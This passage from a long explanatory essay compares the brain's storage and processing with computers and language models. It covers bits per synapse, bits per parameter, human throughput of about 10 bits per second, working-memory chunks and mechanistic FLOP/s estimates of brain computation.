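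Networks can store more patterns if fewer neurons are active in each. According to *The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system*, the number of patterns that CA3, another part of the hippocampus, can retrieve is proportional to the number of modifiable synapses each neuron receives from others in the network, and roughly inversely proportional to the fraction of neurons active. In an example that the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls often uses, 12,000 such synapses per neuron and 2% activity allow about 36,000 patterns, or three per synapse. But a pattern with so few active neurons carries only 0.14 bits per neuron, so the network still stores only about 0.4 bits per synapse. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* adds that the settings that maximize the number of retrievable patterns don't always maximize the bits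 stored per synapse. A brain that evolved to keep many memories retrievable might therefore leave much of its capacity unused.

Unlike real synapses, Hopfield's weights can also grow without limit. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, studied synapses with a limited number of strengths, in which new memories automatically overwrite old ones. Neurons with few enough of these synapses store about as much as they would with unlimited weights. But when a neuron has very many synapses with only two strengths each, the information it stores grows only as the square root of their number, so it needs four times as many synapses to store twice as much.

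Brains probably need redundancy as well. Small spines can disappear within days, as Karbowski and Urban point out, but people keep some memories for decades. *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage* models how a group of synapses can preserve information even as individual synapses appear and disappear. This takes more synapses than it would if each one lasted. Many synapses also mainly do work other than storing memories, such as detecting edges in what the eyes see. Their strengths carry information, but no memory test would reveal it.

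Capacity could also be higher than 4.7 bits per synapse. Learning can create new synapses, and choosing one of 1,000 possible partners for a synapse takes ten bits, more than twice as many as setting its strength. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* also reports synergy between synapses in Hopfield networks, where several synapses together can carry information that none of them carries alone. So 4.7 bits is an upper limit only if memory consists entirely of synaptic strengths and those strengths are no more precise than the spine measurements suggest.

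### Bits per parameter in artificial networks

Researchers can train an artificial network on known data and measure how much it stores, which nobody can do with a brain. In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) invented people and gave each one random facts from fixed lists, such as a birthday, birthplace, university and employer. Each person's facts carried about 48 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained language models of different sizes on these biographies and calculated how many bits of the facts the models had learned. The models stored about one bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact and about two after 1,000. Rounding each parameter to eight bits didn't reduce the two-bit figure, but rounding to four bits cut it to 0.7.

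In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings instead. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. They measured how many bits the trained model saved when used to compress its training data. The total rose as they added data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters doubled the storage used for each parameter but raised the amount memorised only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

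Each 16-bit parameter therefore holds memorised information equal to less than a quarter of the bits it takes up, even on hardware with almost no noise. It would be surprising if synapses used all of their distinguishable strengths when parameters use so few of theirs. But the similarity between 3.6 bits per parameter and 4.1 bits per synapse is a coincidence, because the first figure measures information recovered from a network and the second measures the variety of synapse sizes in a tissue sample.

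Training also has advantages that a brain lacks. It adjusts every parameter towards a single goal and repeats the same data as often as necessary, while a person may see something only once. Allen-Zhu and Li's result for 100 exposures suggests that repetition matters a lot. If synapses did as well as the best-trained parameters and stored two bits each, 10¹⁴ of them would still hold 200,000 times Landauer's estimate.

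### Memory in molecules

These calculations all assume that synapses store memories. The psychologist Randy Gallistel disagrees. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), he and Adam King discuss desert ants, which wander in search of food and then run straight back to the nest. To do this, an ant has to keep a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. Gallistel argues that a synapse is poorly suited to storing such a number, because its strength blends the effects of many experiences and nobody has explained how a brain would recover a particular distance from it. He suggests that neurons store numbers in molecules, perhaps in RNA.

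RNA has four bases, so each position in a strand can hold two bits, and a strand of 1,000 bases can hold 2,000. Two dozen such strands could hold about as much information as 10,000 synapses storing 4.7 bits each. If neurons store memories in RNA, the number of synapses does not set an upper limit on the brain's memory capacity.

The best evidence for storage inside the cell comes from Fredrik Johansson and colleagues (2014), who studied Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, in ferrets. They repeatedly stimulated one set of a cell's inputs and, a fixed fraction of a second later, a separate fibre that also signals to the cell. The cell came to pause its firing at about the time the second stimulus was due. The surrounding circuit probably didn't provide the timing, because the researchers stimulated the inputs directly and the timing stayed the same when they blocked inhibition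 from neighbouring neurons. But a delay is a single number, which a chemical reaction with an adjustable speed could store without anything like a code in RNA.

Nobody has found machinery that could write a pattern of spikes into a molecule's sequence, or read it back quickly enough. Making a protein from a gene takes minutes, while people often recall a name in under a second. There is also direct evidence that changing synapses changes memories. Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues (2014) taught rats to fear the stimulation of certain inputs to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Weakening those synapses removed the fear, and strengthening them brought it back. Gallistel could reply that the synapses only give access to a memory stored elsewhere.

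An experiment by Tomás Ryan and colleagues (2015) is harder to interpret. They gave mice a drug that blocks protein production just after the mice had learned to fear a place. The synapses of the neurons involved in the learning didn't strengthen as they usually would, and the mice showed much less fear when they returned to the place. But the mice froze when the researchers activated those neurons with light, so something about the memory had survived without the stronger synapses. Ryan and colleagues think it was the pattern of connections between the neurons, which would still put the memory in the synapses. Molecular storage remains possible, but storage in synapses has much more experimental support.

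### A gap of five to six powers of ten

At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 470,000 times Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ bits. At two bits each, the ratio is 200,000. With 10¹⁵ synapses, it can reach the millions.

Memory tests certainly miss skills and a lot of visual detail, and the gap could exist because they miss most of what people retain. But to fill 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits in 1.5 × 10⁹ waking seconds, a person would have to retain more than 300,000 bits every second, compared with Landauer's estimate of two, and no experiment has found a rate close to that.

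Interference could explain part of the gap. If each synapse stored only as much as a weight in the Hopfield example, 10¹⁴ synapses would store 2.8 × 10¹³ bits, which is 28,000 times Landauer's figure. If the brain also used 100 synapses to do the work of one, so that memories survived the loss of spines, the ratio would fall to 280. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, because no one has measured how redundant human memory is. Unused capacity and synapses that do other work could account for the rest of the gap.

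Another possibility is that much of the variation in synaptic strength is random. Moravec notes that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, so genes can't specify hundreds of trillions of bits of synaptic strengths. The rest has to come from experience or chance.

*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, a study of mouse visual cortex, suggests that chance plays a large part in synapse size. Between the neurons studied, synapse size was well described as the sum of a two-valued component and a continuous one. When two synapses joined the same pair of neurons, their two-valued components usually matched, but their continuous components didn't. The continuous component may mostly reflect spontaneous fluctuations. If so, shared activity determines at most about one bit of the information in each of these synapses' sizes, far less than in the rat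 hippocampus, where paired synapses matched closely at every size.

Karbowski and Urban found that spine sizes are almost as random as they could be for a given average size. Sizes would be this random if synapses used their storage capacity efficiently, but also if they varied by chance, so the spread of sizes alone can't show how much of the capacity holds memories.

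## How fast does a person think?

Landauer's figure of two bits per second is the rate at which people commit information to memory, but they also use information that they don't keep. A typist can copy a page without a mistake and remember none of it. Throughput measures this use of information as the rate, in bits per second, at which a person's choices settle something uncertain, such as which key comes next.

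*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of throughput from decades of experiments and from recent memory and video-game competitions, and concludes that people work at about 10 bits per second.

### A typist, a cube and a deck of cards

A typist who produces 120 words a minute makes ten keystrokes a second, at five characters per word. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each keystroke would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, for a total of about 48 bits per second. But English is predictable, and a "u" after a "q", for example, adds almost no information. In 1951 Shannon had people guess a text one letter at a time and found that each character carries only about one bit. The typist's throughput is therefore about 10 bits per second.

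Shannon's estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, so the typist's rate could be from 6 to 13 bits per second. The typist's speed of 120 words a minute is also unusually fast. The New York Times (2024) reports an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, or about 4 bits per second.

Perhaps typists think faster than they can move their fingers. To check, Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry did this in a record 12.78 seconds, about 5.5 of which he spent looking. A cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. (Zheng and Meister's preprint gives the number of arrangements as 4.3 × 10¹⁶, but their 65 bits is right for 10¹⁹.)

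Memorising a shuffled deck of cards gives a somewhat higher rate. A deck can be ordered in 52!, or about 2²²⁶, ways, so its order carries about 226 bits. The 2018 world record holder studied a deck for 12.74 seconds, which gives 17.7 bits per second. In a longer contest, the record is 1,467 binary digits after five minutes of study, or 4.9 bits per second.

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argued that fingers and voices can't be the main bottleneck, because information enters the brain at about the same rate even when people don't have to act on it yet. Memorisation contests test memory as well as perception, though, and Zheng and Meister say it is hard to see how to measure perception without a delay of at least a few seconds. World records also come from people who have trained for years, whereas an amateur who needs five minutes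 to memorise a deck of cards takes in 0.75 bits per second.

### From 5 to 50 bits per second

To calculate throughput, Zheng and Meister start with the entropy of someone's actions, the average number of bits needed to specify the next action. They subtract the entropy that remains once an observer knows the task and everything that has happened so far. In symbols, I = H(A) − H(A|C), where A is the action and C is the context.

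Suppose one of eight lamps lights up at random and a woman presses the matching key. If she never makes a mistake, each press carries three bits of information about which lamp lit up. If one press in ten is wrong, and her mistakes are spread evenly over the other seven keys, the errors reduce the average by 0.75 bits, to 2.25 bits per press.

Zheng and Meister list these rates:

| Activity | Length of performance | Bits per second |
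|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a key to match a signal | Minutes | About 5 |
| Tetris, top players | Minutes | About 7 |
| Typing English | Minutes to hours | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional player | Minutes | 10 |
| Moving quickly between targets | About 15 seconds | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a cube | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | Minutes to hours | About 13 |
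| Memorising a deck of cards | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Minutes | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Under a minute | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Half a second | 30–50 |

Some of the higher rates depend on generous assumptions. For reading, Zheng and Meister assume the eyes take in seven to nine letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds, which would mean 340 to 540 words a minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second at one bit per letter.

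The speech figure comes from Christophe Coupé and colleagues, who multiplied syllables per second by the information in each syllable, given the one before it. But listeners can use much more context than one syllable. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites a word-level estimate of about 13 bits per second. This matches Zheng and Meister's figure for listening, which they got by applying Shannon's estimate of one bit per character to a narrator speaking 160 words a minute.

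Object recognition has a high bit rate partly because it is brief. Someone who can identify any of 30,000 objects in half a second takes in about 15 bits, or 30 bits per second, but she probably couldn't keep identifying two unrelated objects every second for an hour.

Zheng and Meister's figure of 7 bits per second for Tetris seems too low. They allow up to 36 placements per piece and three or four pieces a second, which works out to 16 to 21 bits per second. That range is an upper bound, because good players avoid most of the 36 placements. For StarCraft, they assume that each action carries one bit, the same as a typed character.

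With these changes, most of the longer performances fall between about 4 and 20 bits per second. That range is narrow for such different activities, but it doesn't show that people have one fixed speed. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and estimated a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) studied people following a moving target. It separated movements they could predict from corrections they had to make, and found that the information in the corrections increased with the difficulty of the task. So a low rate on an easy task may only mean that the task didn't require more.

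### A hundred million bits in for every bit out

A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so an eye's six million cones can transmit about 1.6 × 10⁹. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹ and divide it by 10 bits per second, their estimate for human behaviour. This gives a ratio of 10⁸ between sensory input and behavioural output, which Meister calls "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

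The ratio depends on where the information rate is measured. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. At 50 spikes per second and two bits per spike, they could carry 10⁸ bits per second, which reduces the ratio to 10⁷. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of about 10⁷ bits per second for the human retina, based on recordings from guinea pigs. That estimate gives a ratio of 10⁶.

The ratio also discounts predictable information in the denominator but not in the numerator. Zheng and Meister credit the typist with only one bit per character because they discount everything a reader could have guessed. But the figure of 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second counts each cone's signal in full, even though neighbouring cones receive nearly the same light and that light changes little from one moment to the next. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 1.5 × 10⁹ bits per second, while streaming it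 takes about five million, according to The New York Times. Streaming needs fewer bits because most of each frame resembles the one before and because viewers don't notice some of the missing detail. Dividing the visual rate by the same factor of 300 would still leave it several hundred thousand times the typist's.

Zheng and Meister also use 10 bits per second to estimate the most a person could learn. Someone who took in information at that rate for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 4 gigabytes. This is ten times Landauer's lifetime estimate but still far less than the brain's synapses could hold.

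That limit would not hold if a lot of information entered the brain unconsciously. Zheng and Meister respond with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the full 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Learning the new range perfectly would take only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But this calculation measures only the information needed to describe one change in the kittens' surroundings, not everything their brains learned from those surroundings, so it is weak evidence that unconscious learning always involves so little information.

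### Does balance count?

In a 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* Comment, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected to the 10-bit figure. According to Xie and Alanwar, the Comment argues that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's throughput. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

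It is hard to say how much higher the rate would be. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. This assumes 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, described ten times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). The figure would be the same for someone asleep, because the calculation describes every joint from scratch each time. Joints move smoothly and often together, so most of a posture can be predicted from the previous one. On the other hand, ten positions per joint is too coarse to describe threading a needle.

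Zheng and Meister's original paper contains a partial answer. They count only differences that matter to the task, so they ignore whether a typist holds down a key for 91 or 92 milliseconds. They also distinguish an "outer brain", which handles the fast, detailed signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner brain", which uses a few bits per second to decide what to do. If the figure of 10 bits per second describes only the inner brain, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski mostly agree with it.

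But Zheng and Meister also say that human behaviour, "including motor function", has a limit of 10 bits per second, and the objection to this claim is stronger. Someone standing on a moving bus stays upright by making small corrections at the ankles and hips. These corrections matter to the task, so by Zheng and Meister's own rule they should count. Measuring their information would require separating the necessary corrections from wobble, which neither the 465-bit calculation nor a keyboard experiment does.

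In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) uses cube-solving to show how a low rate of choices can produce complicated movement. A skilled solver may decide which face to turn, or which practised sequence to use, only a few times a second. Each turn also requires her to position her fingers, adjust her grip and correct small errors by touch, but trained reflexes and the cube's mechanism handle most of this.

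The choice of signal can change the answer even for typing. The same minute of typing comes to 10 bits per second if the observer knows English, and to 48 if the observer treats all the keys as equally likely. Sorting each keystroke's duration into 50 equally common classes adds 56 bits per second, which raises the 48 to 104. An observer who has memorized the manuscript learns only where the mistakes are.

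Some people expect brain implants to reveal a much faster stream of thought. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes such implants, would communicate through one at about 10 bits per second. Jiang points out that existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so the speed of any hidden stream is still unknown. The implants that Zheng and Meister describe are slower than typing. One decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. But these systems help paralysed people, and the decoding may limit their speed.

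### Arithmetic by hand

Measuring a person's speed in instructions per second requires a different test, in which the person follows a procedure step by step, as a computer does. Until the mid-twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for someone who calculated by hand. Moravec estimates that people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second, or a millionth of a MIPS.

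A person multiplying two seven-digit numbers with pencil and paper performs about 0.007 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Seven digits is about the precision of a common floating-point format, so the whole multiplication counts as one operation. It requires 49 single-digit products, which take 98 seconds at two seconds each, including carrying. Adding up the seven rows might take another 40 seconds, for a total of 138 seconds.

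Counting smaller steps gives a higher speed. For each of the 49 products, the person reads two digits, recalls their product, adds the carried digit, writes down one digit and remembers what to carry next. If reading each digit counts as a step, that is six steps in two seconds, or three per second. Moravec's figure falls between the two counts, and all three are plausible because nothing about a person determines how much work one instruction should include.

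Carlsmith estimates that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the human brain. That is about 10¹⁷ times the 0.007 FLOP/s of a person calculating with pencil and paper. Both estimates can be right, because a machine that read the digits and guided the pencil the way a person does would perform an enormous number of operations for every digit it wrote.

### How long does a mental step take?

Psychologists have also built models that divide thinking into steps of a fixed length. In 1983 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published the Model Human Processor, which *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes as a set of heuristics for predicting how people perform simple computer tasks. It treats a person as three processors, with typical cycle times of 100 milliseconds for perception and 70 each for thought and movement. Pressing a key when a light comes on takes one cycle of each, or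 240 milliseconds. If the person first has to decide whether two letters match, the model adds at least one more cycle of thought.

Card, Moran and Newell chose 70 milliseconds as a typical cycle time from the speeds of simple mental acts in earlier experiments. For example, comparing a digit with one in memory took about 33 milliseconds, and comparing a nonsense syllable took 73. In an experiment Landauer published in 1962, counting silently took 167 milliseconds per number. Card, Moran and Newell gave the full range for a cycle as 25 to 170 milliseconds and said that it gets shorter with effort and practice.

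Many of these speeds come from the slope of a graph. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg gave people up to six digits to remember, then showed them another digit and asked whether it was in the set. Each additional digit in memory increased the response time by about 38 milliseconds. If people compare the new digit with the remembered ones one at a time, each comparison takes about 38 milliseconds. But they might compare it with all of them at once, more slowly when there are more digits. The slope could be the same, and 38 milliseconds would then not be the time one comparison takes.

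ACT-R, a computer model of cognition that John Anderson and his colleagues developed, applies if-then rules one at a time, such as "if the goal is to add 3 and 4, recall their sum". Each step, in which the model applies one rule, takes 50 milliseconds. Researchers usually keep this number fixed and adjust others, such as how long it takes to recall a fact, until the model's response times match those of people. Using the same step length for many tasks makes it harder to fit the model to any result after the fact. Still, a response of 700 milliseconds could consist of 14 steps of 50 milliseconds or 10 of 70, so researchers can't determine the step length from total times unless they already know how many steps there are.

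A person with these cycle times takes 14 to 20 mental steps per second. This rate shouldn't be written as 0.00002 MIPS, because a mental step has no exact definition like the one a processor's manual gives for each instruction. The modeler decides what a step includes, and it can be something like recognising a friend's face. Even AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs roughly a billion arithmetic operations per photograph.

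With practice, a person also gets more done in each step. A child adding 3 and 4 may count up from 3, while an adult just remembers 7. ACT-R represents this kind of learning by combining rules that often follow each other, so that one 50-millisecond step replaces several. The person gets faster without taking more steps per second.

### Why working memory is measured in chunks

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, such as the digit to carry in a multiplication. If its capacity were a fixed number of bits, people should remember fewer items when each item carries more information. Miller's 1956 paper reviewed experiments that tested this. People could repeat back about nine binary digits (9 bits), seven decimal digits (23 bits), or five words from a list of 1,000 (50 bits). The number of items fell by less than half while the number of bits rose more than fivefold.

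Miller concluded that the limit applies to "chunks", his word for familiar units, like the groups of pieces that a chess master remembers as single items. He described how Sidney Smith trained himself to translate groups of binary digits into single numbers, such as 101 into 5. With groups of up to five digits, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits. He did this by packing more digits into each chunk, so it didn't show that he could hold more chunks.

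People can also group things without training. Someone who hears a seven-digit phone number may remember it as a group of three and a group of four. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that Miller's seven is too high because of this grouping. He looked at experiments that made grouping and silent repetition difficult, for example by showing several items only briefly or by ending a list without warning. People in these experiments remembered about four chunks.

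A chunk isn't a perfect unit either, because larger chunks seem to take up more room. When Herbert Simon tested himself in the 1970s, he could repeat about seven short words but only about three long familiar phrases. Some evidence also suggests that memory has a limit in bits. In a 2009 experiment, Timothy Brady, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez showed people coloured circles in which certain colours often appeared together. As people learned the pairs, the number of colours they remembered rose from about three to about five. The amount of information they remembered stayed roughly constant, because each colour in a familiar pair made the other more predictable.

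Even so, a limit in bits doesn't measure all the information a chunk makes available. If a chunk identifies one of 100,000 things that a person knows, it takes about 16.6 bits, and four chunks take about 66, or roughly eight bytes. But one of those things might be a chess opening or the plot of *Hamlet*. The details are in long-term memory, and the chunk only has to identify which ones to use. Xie and Alanwar give an example from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. When every named concept in a definition is replaced with its full meaning, the definition's length grows exponentially with the number of layers of concepts. With the names left in, its length stays roughly constant, so a mathematician can think about it without keeping the full expansion in mind.

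Unlike human working memory, a computer's main memory holds a fixed number of bits whatever they mean, and a byte stays the same until the computer changes it or loses power. Working memory holds more when the material is familiar, loses things within seconds if people are distracted, and mixes up letters that sound alike, such as B and V. A processor's few registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, are a closer match, especially when they hold the addresses of larger items elsewhere, though they don't confuse similar numbers either.

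A language model's context window is the amount of text it can use at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token resembles a chunk in that a common word may be one token, while a nonsense word of the same length takes several. But the model's developers fix its list of tokens before training, while a person can form a new chunk in the middle of a conversation.

The biggest difference between a context window and working memory is that the context window has to hold everything a model learns from a novel, because the model's parameters normally stay the same while it reads. The window can contain every word, and the model can refer back to the exact text, though it may not always find or use the right passage. A person who has reached the last chapter has only a few chunks in working memory, but she remembers the characters and most of the plot because reading has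 changed her long-term memory. Comparing four chunks with hundreds of thousands of tokens leaves out most of what she remembers. A fairer comparison would also let her keep the book and turn back to any page.

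## How many operations per second does counting neural events imply?

A computer can multiply two seven-digit numbers in one floating-point operation. A person doing it on paper takes over two minutes, and in that time somewhere between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ spikes arrive at synapses in their brain. The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count these spikes and decide how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one.

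Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. A neuron affects the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends, so a program that turned the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones could replace the neuron, even if it ignored most of the cell's chemistry. The total is the number of operations per second needed to simulate ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and any other signals that matter.

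### Counting spikes at synapses

The cost of spikes arriving at synapses is the product of three numbers:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes arriving at each synapse per second × FLOPs per arriving spike

Multiplying 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike gives 10¹³ FLOP/s. With 10¹⁵ synapses, one spike per second and 100 FLOPs per spike, the estimate is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Middle values of 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOPs per spike give about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

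The synapse counts span the usual range from electron microscopy. The average firing rate is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. But recordings from living animals usually show averages between 0.01 and 10 times a second, and even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

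The brain's energy supply also limits how often neurons can fire, because after each spike a neuron uses energy to pump charged atoms back across its membrane. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he chose assumptions that all lowered the estimated energy use per spike, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith gives these calculations the most weight and uses a range of 0.1 to 1. Lennie's figures are for the cortex, which has about a fifth of the brain's neurons, so applying this range to the whole brain assumes that neurons elsewhere fire about as rarely. If the average were 10, the high estimate would rise to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

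The simplest estimate counts each spike arriving at a synapse as one FLOP. A program can represent the spike's effect on the receiving neuron's voltage by adding the synapse's strength to a running total for that neuron. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition doesn't need to be very precise. Computers often use 32 bits for each number, but Bartol and colleagues found that a synapse's distinguishable strengths amount to only about 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that eight-bit numbers would be enough.

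A real synapse's effect takes time, though. Channels in the receiving cell's membrane open and then close, and the timing can affect when the cell fires. In a 2010 estimate, Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs for this response, assuming it lasts 20 milliseconds. Synapses also fail to release their chemical much of the time, but a program can imitate that by drawing a random number, which probably takes little computation. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOPs covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for complications that nobody has identified. He admits that his choices of "low" and "high" are not principled, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is a range of plausible models, not a statistical confidence interval.

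The calculation also counts no operations for a synapse between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at regular time steps, whether or not a spike has arrived. At a thousand steps per second and one FLOP per synapse per step, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even without added complications. Carlsmith thinks these wasted updates are an engineering problem that better hardware could avoid. If he is wrong, his range is too low by a few powers of ten. A few neurons may need even shorter steps, such as some in the owl's auditory system that respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds.

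### Deciding when to fire

The program also has to determine when each neuron fires. This can take about as many operations as processing the spikes that arrive at synapses. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but a synapse receives a spike only once a second or less, while a program might check each neuron a thousand times a second to see whether it should fire.

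The cost of each check depends on how closely the program imitates a neuron:

| Model of a neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear unit (ReLU) | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | About 10¹⁷ |

A ReLU, which is common in artificial neural networks, outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons, such as firing quickly at first and then slowing down. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates how charged atoms flow through different kinds of channel in the neuron's membrane.

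Carlsmith uses the ReLU and Hodgkin-Huxley figures as his low and high estimates, which gives firing decisions the same range as synapses. He thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, partly because simpler models have predicted real spikes fairly well. In one test, researchers injected a randomly varying current into neurons in a dish. A simple model with a moving threshold predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, and 82% of the spikes of an interneuron, which connects nearby cells. Even a perfect model would miss some, because a real neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same current. In another study, a model predicted the output of part of a rat's hippocampus during a memory task with about 95% accuracy.

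However, the first test injected current into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, so it left out what may be the hardest part. Nobody knows how accurate a prediction has to be, either. A program could predict the loudness of a conversation and who will speak next without being able to produce a sensible sentence, and a neuron model with a good score might similarly miss what matters.

Small circuits with a known function allow a better test. About 30 neurons produce the rhythms that control the stomach muscles of a crab or lobster. Models made of Hodgkin-Huxley-type neurons can reproduce these rhythms. Very different combinations of synapse strengths produce nearly the same rhythm, so a model doesn't have to match those of a particular animal. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models can't reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of operation.

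### How complicated is one neuron?

The simplest models treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. Real dendrites can produce their own spikes, so ten inputs that arrive together on one branch may have a different effect from ten spread over the whole cell. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason why dendrites might not add much computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and a program adds them up and applies one "nonlinearity" (a step, such as a threshold, that makes the output something other than a simple sum). If each addition takes one FLOP and the nonlinearity takes ten, the total is 1,010 FLOPs. Now suppose the inputs arrive on ten branches. Each branch adds up its 100 inputs and applies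 a nonlinearity before passing the result to the cell body, which does the same with the ten results. That takes 1,120 FLOPs, only 11% more. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branches than inputs. Even 1,000 branches would add only 11,000 FLOPs, or about 11 times the original number.

This argument works if the program already processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts operations only when a spike arrives. If each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. Recalculating ten branches every millisecond would add 100 FLOPs per millisecond, a hundred times as many as the synapses require. The program could recalculate a branch only when something changes, but nobody has shown how much computation this would save.

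The best-known evidence for a much higher number of operations comes from a 2021 study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They wanted to know how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the larger neurons in the cortex. They sent random spikes to its synapses and recorded the voltage in its cell body and the spikes it produced. Then they trained artificial networks to predict this output from the same input, millisecond by millisecond.

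The network Carlsmith discusses comes from the preprint and had seven layers of 128 units each. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage and predicted the cell's spikes very accurately. The published paper reports that five to eight layers are needed. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect on the cell depends on the local voltage and lasts longer than that of other fast receptors. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

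For each millisecond of output, every layer of the seven-layer network uses 35 milliseconds of its input. The first layer connects 1,278 inputs to 128 units, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers each connect 128 inputs to 128 units, which adds 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million, of each operation. The total is about 9 million multiplications and 9 million additions per millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

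Multiplying by 10¹¹ treats every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell. But more than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have few synapses each. If only the 10 to 20 billion neurons in the cortex needed such a network, the total would be 2 to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Beniaguev and his colleagues also thought a smaller network could probably do the same job. However, they imitated a computer model of a neuron, and the real cell may be more complicated.

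It is also unclear whether the brain uses this complexity. Needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane doesn't mean the hurricane could do the supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real pyramidal cell a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very skeptical that one neuron could do it. Carlsmith doesn't treat the Beniaguev study as strong evidence on its own, but he considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require.

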